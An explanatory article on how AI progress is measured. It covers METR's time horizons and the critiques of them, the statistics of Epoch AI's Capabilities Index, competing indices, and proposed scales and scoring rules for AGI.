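Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but answers to tasks like these are much harder to check that way. This also affects the time horizon measure, because a suite that a program can mark will contain mostly the kind of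 work that developers can train for.

### The cost of timing people

METR typically needs about four people to attempt each task, which quickly becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose it pays $100 an hour and wants four successful attempts at each task. A one-hour task then costs $400, a 40-hour task costs $16,000, and a set of 30 such 40-hour tasks costs $480,000. Each failed attempt at a 40-hour task can cost as much as another $4,000 without producing a completion time.

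Long tasks also take time to measure. One person working full time needs 16 weeks for a 640-hour task. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will have doubled by about the time that person finishes.

METR therefore uses estimates for most of its long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of all tasks in version 1.1. The share is much higher among tasks of at least eight hours, since METR had human times for only five of those 31. The first version had human times for six of its 14 tasks of that length, so the number of long tasks with human times did not grow even though the number of long tasks more than doubled.

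Errors in separate estimates partly cancel out across many tasks, but a bias that experts share does not. If they tend to underestimate the time big projects take by half, for instance, adding more projects won't correct the bias.

METR has tried other tests that don't require people to complete very long tasks unaided. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark built with Epoch AI, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could already complete versions that would take people weeks before METR put the best model's general horizon at about one week, so the horizon depends on the kind of task.

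METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot study in which people worked with an AI model to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The cost per person stays the same however capable the models become. But the method gives only a ratio between two models on one task, so METR would need a chain of such comparisons to follow progress over several years.

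METR has also looked for evidence inside companies. In October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that it estimated the speedup at possibly a factor of two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions. Outsiders can't repeat that assessment, but they can recalculate the time horizons up to version 1.1 because METR published its data and code.

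### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Two statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried.

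Their criticism mostly concerns models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

They warn that the relationship could become flat or steep again for longer tasks. If week-long projects are only slightly harder for AI than two-day ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. METR would need results from many tasks in that range to notice this.

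*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. People need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a big leap. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found supports the essay's argument. Still, a manager deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job can use a horizon without assuming that its steps are equal.

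In some fields, the time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to models' success on questions about videos, and another team's similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems. It finds the horizons useful for ranking models, but says they summarize one benchmark and depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks.

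### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project, and their results can't be scored automatically. METR acknowledges this difference and compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate people's jobs.

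Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. He used a composite index to estimate the horizons METR would find for the same models. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

Naam compares extrapolated horizons for self-contained tasks with records of ordinary work, so these ratios include both errors in the extrapolation and the real difference between the two kinds of work. They don't show that METR's measurements are wrong by that much.

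He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. This is more serious for METR, which has argued that horizons in different fields start at different levels but grow at similar exponential rates. If growth on real work is consistently slower, forecasters can't just apply a fixed discount to METR's chart. But four months is only about one doubling, which is too short to establish a different trend.

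### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, tested how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, the attempts that failed and the tasks that no person completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

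The trend is steadier because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If METR's engineers were all twice as fast as typical ones, every task would take a typical engineer twice as long as METR recorded. Correcting for this would double every model's horizon but leave the time between doublings unchanged. An error of this kind shifts the forecast date at which models reach a given horizon, but not by much. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

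The reanalysis also found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. People who give up would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so the recorded times are too short. METR's adjustment for errors in task lengths had lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. One correction raises horizons and the other lowers them, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

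METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who finished them unusually fast. That would make the measured doubling time too long. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 32 in 20 months, which is five doublings of four months each. If the longest tasks would take a typical engineer twice the recorded time, while the times for short tasks are accurate, the true rise is from 1 hour to 64, or six doublings of about 3.3 months each. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the necessary records.

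## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR runs every model on one suite of timed tasks and has to write longer tasks when models can complete the existing ones. Epoch AI instead builds its long series from existing benchmarks, using a composite index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is one number computed from scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, so few benchmarks can distinguish among the models of 2023 and also among those of 2026. The index links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them.

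### How one model links two tests

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes that level.

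Suppose an old exam has a difficulty of 100 and a new one 130, both with a slope of 0.1. The formula gives these expected scores for three invented models.

| Model | Ability | Old exam (*D* = 100) | New exam (*D* = 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 110 | 73% | 12% |
| Middle | 130 | 95% | 50% |
| Late | 150 | 99% | 88% |

Evaluators see only the scores, and they rarely have all of them. Say the early model took only the old exam and the late model took only the new one. Nobody can compare 73% on one exam with 88% on the other. But the middle model took both, and the formula also works backwards:

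*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *a*.

The middle model scored 95% on the old exam, which puts it about 30 points above that exam, and 50% on the new one, which puts it level with that. So the new exam is about 30 points harder. The early model is 10 points above the old exam, and therefore 20 below the new one. The late model is 20 points above the new exam, so it leads the early model by 40 points, although the two have no test in common.

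This calculation assumes the slopes are known, but in practice evaluators have to estimate them too, and one shared model isn't enough for that. If the early model had also taken the new exam and scored 2% instead of 12%, the new exam's slope would be about 0.2. The late model's 88% would then put it only 10 points above that exam, and its lead over the early model would shrink to 30 points. Evaluators therefore use a computer to fit all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from every available score.

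Slopes differ a lot between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The best ECI score rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025. At that pace, leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about 22 months on WeirdML and about 8 months on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a gentle slope lasts longer but is worse at separating two models of similar ability.

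### What fixes the scale

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 500 to every *C* and *D* would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. The makers therefore have to set the scale's starting point and unit size by convention.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used one benchmark to set its scale. It gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and on that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI uses two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

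A score of 174 therefore places a model 24 points above GPT-5's 150, or 1.2 times the distance between the two reference models. It does not mean the model is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch fixed the scores of the two reference models, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin is the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### Few shared models

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802, so more than four-fifths of the scores were missing. They left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch's current rule is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for things like random guessing.

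Scores outside that range link tests less reliably. In the invented example, the middle model scored 95% on the old exam. With 500 questions, luck could easily add two points, and a score of 97% would make the new exam look 35 points harder instead of 30. Errors also build up along a chain of tests. If each link has an independent standard error of 3 points, four links have a combined standard error of 6, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of links. A bias in the same direction at every link grows faster, because its full size is added each time.

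A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when almost every model fails it, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's, even though both come from the same formula.

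### Several skills in one number

The formula assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. This is roughly true of current models. On average, the fitted abilities accounted for 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-benchVerified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

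Epoch now publishes separate indices for some fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone choosing a programming assistant would learn more from the software engineering scores than from the overall ranking, in which Astra led by two points.

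The overall ranking also depends on which tests Epoch includes and how it divides them up. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but it enters the calculation as a single score. Splitting it into two exams of 8,000 questions each would double its influence without adding any information. Fitting the formula to individual questions would fix this, but many benchmark makers publish only total scores.

### Selective reporting

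Epoch runs some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and takes other results from outside sources, whose harnesses vary, which can change scores substantially. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model averaged 55% over 16 runs by Epoch, which attributed the gap to different settings. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, those ten percentage points correspond to about 4 points of ability.

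Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model performs at 155 on coding tests and 145 on tests with images. If its developer reports only the coding results, the index will place the model near 155, because the fit skips missing scores. The four-score rule doesn't help if all four scores are for coding. The best protection is for Epoch to run a broad set of tests on every important model itself, which costs more than collecting published results.

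### From the Rosetta Stone to a record of 174

Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone research and employed two of the paper's five authors, as Epoch AI discloses in its summary of the work. A company whose models appear in a ranking has an interest in how the ranking works, but Ho and colleagues published their code, and their list put OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at or near the top.

They found that the best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also found a possible acceleration in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. In simulations, their method usually detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that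 had none, so they recommend using it only to flag changes for closer study.

Epoch AI launched the public index in 2025 with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* advertises the index as "Saturation-proof". This is true of the scale, which has no maximum, but the index can separate the best models only while some of its tests are still hard for them, so somebody has to keep writing harder tests.

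Scores can change after publication because each new result enters the same calculation as all the old ones. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had not changed, so new test results had probably moved the scores. The top five models then scored between 166 and 169, so a revision of two or three points could have changed their order.

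In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian statistical method. The earlier method found the single set of abilities and difficulties that best fitted the scores. The new one estimates the range of values that are plausible given the scores, and reports the average with a 90% interval. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified margins of error and to compare models directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that past scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

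Epoch can now put a 72% probability on Astra being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, with which it shared first place in October, and a 99% probability on Astra being more capable than Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the formula and the choice of benchmarks are right. They also compare overall capability, so Astra can still trail Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as it did in Lee's breakdown.

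Under the new method's formula, no finite ability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that score by itself would put a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, whereas 99.5% would put it 53 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the choice of 99.9% is arbitrary, and it matters more as models get more perfect scores. Saturated tests can therefore still distort the index, even though its scale has no ceiling. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within a week of the announcement.

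Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set the current record of 174, beating Astra's 169. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the record had risen by about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, a five-point gain would have taken more than three months, but this one took about two. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research, but point out that Fable's score is a single data point.

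### Auditing the benchmarks

Faults in a benchmark carry over into any index built from it. Ho and colleagues used FrontierMath as one of their benchmarks in 2025, months before Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Unless Epoch knows a benchmark's noise ceiling and adjusts for it, the fit will make the benchmark seem harder than it is or the best models seem less able than they are.

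In October 2026 Epoch began publishing Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an effort to audit benchmarks, meant to provide consistent information on their quality. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Researcher, Benchmark Reviews* asks for someone to examine a steady stream of new benchmarks closely, using coding agents but "without delegating your judgment". It gives earlier reviews of SWE-bench Verified and of OSWorld, a test of computer use, as examples to follow.

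Of the eight benchmarks that Mantell and Stewart list two weeks later, Epoch graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and gave no verdict on the other four because they didn't come with enough information. Epoch picked the eight itself, so they can't show what share of all benchmarks is faulty. But the four without a verdict point to a problem that no statistical method can fix, since outsiders can't correct a test whose makers don't publish enough about it.

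The reviews could also improve the index directly. Ho and colleagues suggest that users give more weight to benchmarks they trust. If Epoch published a second version of the ECI using only benchmarks it had verified, readers could see how much the ranking depends on unverified ones. This would not work yet, because Epoch has verified so few benchmarks that the links between models would be too sparse.

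### Two other designs

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis runs a short list of tests itself and takes a weighted average of the scores. When models master a test, the company replaces it with a harder one, and the average falls. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in mid-2026, although the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in one press report and 53 in a comparison by the marketing software company Improvado. The mix of tests had presumably changed again, since Astra had not become less capable.

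This design gives up a long series of comparable scores. Artificial Analysis could extend the series only by running the old models that are still available on each new mix of tests. But the company avoids most of the ECI's statistical difficulties. It doesn't need to fit slopes or guess at missing results, and a developer can't improve its position by withholding a bad score. Anyone can also recompute the average from the scores on each test. For a buyer choosing among this month's models, these advantages probably matter more than a comparison with models from 2023.

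A 2026 proposal keeps the linking formula but never changes a model's score once it is published. It anchors the scale by setting OpenAI's o1 to 1200 as of its launch in December 2024. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900. Existing models' scores determine the difficulty of each new benchmark, and that benchmark then helps score later models. When the designer replayed several past versions of the Artificial Analysis tests this way, adding benchmarks didn't change any old scores. The rules guarantee that result, so it isn't evidence that the frozen scores were right.

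Freezing an index makes its scores convenient to cite, but it also preserves mistakes. Suppose that, in the example with two exams, the middle model scored 95% on the old exam because it had memorised some of the answers. Without them it would have scored 88%, which puts its ability at 120 instead of 130. Since it scored 50% on the new exam, that exam's difficulty should also be 120, and the late model's ability should be 140. When someone discovers the leak, the index's makers can refit it, discarding the bad score and lowering all three figures by 10. If the index is frozen, the middle model stays at 130, and every later model whose score depends on it stays too high. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show that makers may take a year or more to find such faults.

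The proposal also includes a maintenance plan that would suit the ECI. Under the plan, at least three tests must be harder than the current frontier, no single test may make up more than 40% of the measurement, and any test likely to saturate within six months must be replaced. When the designer applied these rules to the tests then in use, only two were harder than the frontier.

The ECI lets scores change so that earlier ones can be corrected. A statement such as "Astra scores 169" therefore needs a date, much as figures for economic growth do.

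### The top two models at work

In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work to find out what a high score means outside benchmarks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and study planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The assessors applied the standards they expect of human work.

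*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and Astra scored highest, averaging 65% on the marking scheme, but that no model reliably met the standard. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

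Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why benchmark scores and useful work differ. Benchmark makers usually set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, rather than by human performance. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the tests. The ECI can't correct for these problems because they affect most of its benchmarks in the same direction. No point on its scale corresponds to a competent employee either, so a reader can't tell how far a model that scores 174 is from that level.

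The trial had only 11 tasks, so the standard error of a 65% average could be as much as 14 points, which is too large to tell which of two similar models is better. The tasks come from one research organisation, and the people who set the standard also judged the work. But the main finding does not depend on small differences between models. If a score of 174 meant that a model could replace a research assistant, at least one of the leading models should have passed. Epoch also had no obvious reason to make the top models on its own index look worse than they are.

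### Better, but by how much?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (August 2026) accepts that scales like the ECI rank models reasonably well, but argues that they can't show how much better one model is than another. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean the first is 50% better. Ranking requires only that scores roughly track ability, while saying how much better one model is requires an almost exact relationship between the score and the skill the test is supposed to measure, and between that skill and whatever people care about.

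The distances between models on the ECI depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a test is the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. On a straight line, the first gain would be about three times the second. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the curve (*R*² of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve). The data therefore don't show which distances are right. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve mostly alters the gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad trend.

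A bigger worry is that the tests change along with the models. The ECI appears to show faster progress from 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Researchers also introduced many new benchmarks in that period, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are these models' strengths. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 were on average about 1.5 times those of older ones. The new mix of tests may therefore have made steady progress look faster.

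METR's time horizons also seem to speed up in 2024, which Ho and colleagues treat as consistent with their own result. Lewis replies that METR's suite has a similar join, between very short tasks and longer ones, about where the trend speeds up. If both measures have the same flaw, their agreement doesn't confirm the speed-up. Lewis calls the case for such a flaw far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may really be better at separating models, in which case the fit has handled them correctly.

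The distances can also differ from people's impressions. In the Rosetta Stone analysis, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many users had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step feel smaller, or that their data on early models was too thin. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, because the distances came from the assumptions.

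Not everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis, although one reader commented that basically everyone does. According to Lewis, Epoch treats the ECI as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, and interprets a change in its trend as a real change in the speed of progress.

In the best reply, another reader pointed out that temperature had the same difficulty. Two thermometers based on different physical properties can each seem to have an even scale yet agree only at the points where their makers calibrated them to match. Scientists and engineers can work with such measures by checking whether the readings predict the outcomes they need, and rechecking when conditions change. Lewis had also cited the history of temperature as a reason for limited hope, but noted that AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

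On this reply, the index only has to predict benchmark results, which doesn't require its steps to be equal. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected result on each benchmark, and anyone can check those predictions when someone first runs a new model on a benchmark. The Rosetta Stone ability estimates also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone. But METR's tasks are a benchmark too, so this is weak evidence about how well models do ordinary work.

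Epoch could get better evidence by repeating its work trial with each new leading model and plotting the scores against the ECI. It would need many more than 11 tasks, ideally including some from other employers. If a five-point gain regularly came with better work, managers could use the index to decide when to try a new model on a job, even if the steps from 145 to 150 and from 169 to 174 were not the same size.

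## Published scales of progress toward AGI

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not define a score at which a model reaches AGI. Other researchers have published scales that do, so they have had to decide which human abilities count and how to combine them.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels require a system to reach the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally to outperform everyone, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The comparison group depends on the task, so a system's written English is compared only with that of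 adults who are fluent and literate in English. To be a "Competent AGI", a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks.

*Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, a news summary, points out that the scale has neither a list of tests nor a method for choosing them. Morris and colleagues instead asked other researchers to develop a "living benchmark". They rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. Their September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but still gave ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as its examples of Emerging AGI. The scale can't saturate without tests, but researchers also can't use it to settle whether a newer model is Competent.

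### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0% to 100%. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. People who are good at one kind of visual puzzle, for example, are usually good at others, which suggests a broader visual ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and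 bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities and chose ten mental ones, each worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
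| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
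| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into parts that are scored separately. For reasoning, a model can earn two points for deduction, four for finding rules, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting when feedback shows that a rule has changed. GPT-5 got two of the four points for finding rules, none for adapting and full marks for the rest, a total of 7 out of 10. The overall score is the sum of 47 such judgements.

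Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound, for which GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a year later would not have raised a model's score any further. That is reasonable for a scale meant to measure the breadth of human abilities, not how far a model exceeds people at one of them.

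The zero for long-term memory storage means neither model could learn something new and keep it. Typical questions are "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" and "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?" Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia because users have to give such a model the same background in every conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI through a set of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Graders may use the best tests available at the time, and passing a particular test is usually necessary but not enough for full marks. This protects the scale if any one benchmark saturates or leaks. It also lets two careful graders give the same model different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They expect people to publish their own estimates and let readers decide whether the grading is reasonable.

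It is less clear whether a well-educated adult would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. The tasks include calculus, spotting a wrong note in a piece of music, and noticing repeats in a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time. Many graduates would lose points on at least one of these. Unless researchers test a sample of adults on the whole set, nobody can say how far 57% is from an ordinary educated person's score.

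### Why 58% became 57%, and the missing scores for 2026

GPT-5's total score was 58% when the definition of AGI was first published. The current version has 57% in its summary and table, but one sentence in the discussion still has 58%.

The most likely reason for the change is an addition error. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the score in several ways from the earlier figures. Its results can be reproduced only if GPT-5 scored five points for working memory, but the component scores add up to four (two for text, one for images and one for combining senses). Correcting the sum lowers the total by one point without changing any judgement about the model.

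A bigger gap in the record is the lack of scores for newer models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also relied on their published scores when it appeared in November, more than a year after GPT-5's release.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Checking that forecast will require someone to keep grading new models.

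Memory will be the hardest part to grade. Many agents now save notes to a file and read them in the next session, so they could probably produce yesterday's grocery list. But Hendrycks and colleagues call some workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers up a weakness, such as very long prompts in place of lasting memory or a search tool in place of reliable recall. One grader might give the note-taking agent several points for remembering the list, while another might give it zero because the model itself has learned nothing.

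### What an average hides

Suppose model A scores 90% on nine of ten abilities and 0% on the tenth, memory storage, while model B scores 75% on all ten. A's average is higher, 81% to 75%, so it appears closer to AGI even though it could not hold a job that required it to remember what it had learned the day before.

The geometric mean gives the opposite ranking. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. B still gets 75%, but A gets 0% because a single zero makes the product zero.

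Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem. They warn that a model could have a total of 90% and still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati proposes changing the total as well, using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

This is the ordinary average when *p* = 1. It becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's main measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

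| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero on storage, so its true geometric mean is also 0%. Fourati avoided this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks. The 16% depends almost entirely on that choice. If the replacement were one hundredth, GPT-5 would get about 39%.

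The geometric mean can also magnify disagreement between graders. If one grader gives GPT-5 no points for storage and another gives it one point out of ten, their ordinary averages differ by one percentage point, but their geometric means are 16% and about 50%. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to the judgement on which graders are most likely to differ. It also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for reasoning fell from 70% to 19% because it got zero on a part worth one point.

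Fourati supports the combined measure by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% or 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This was probably a coincidence of timing, because the best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since reached 95.8%, and a model would need nearly full marks on all ten abilities to get a similar result on Fourati's measure.

Another solution is to drop the total and set a minimum for each ability. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any group of tests in that family, and the system reaches a level only if every family's score passes a threshold. This makes the weakest ability visible, but the level doesn't change if only the other abilities improve.

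Each average reaches 100% only when every ability is at 100%, but the averages give different estimates of how far away that is. The ten separate scores are more useful than any of the totals for following progress, as Hendrycks and colleagues also say.

### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework that gives no overall score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier benchmarks did not cover the full breadth of human thinking or compare models with people rigorously enough. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI, co-wrote the paper.

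They also divide thinking into ten "faculties", but their list is quite different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes knowing how sure one is of an answer, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once.

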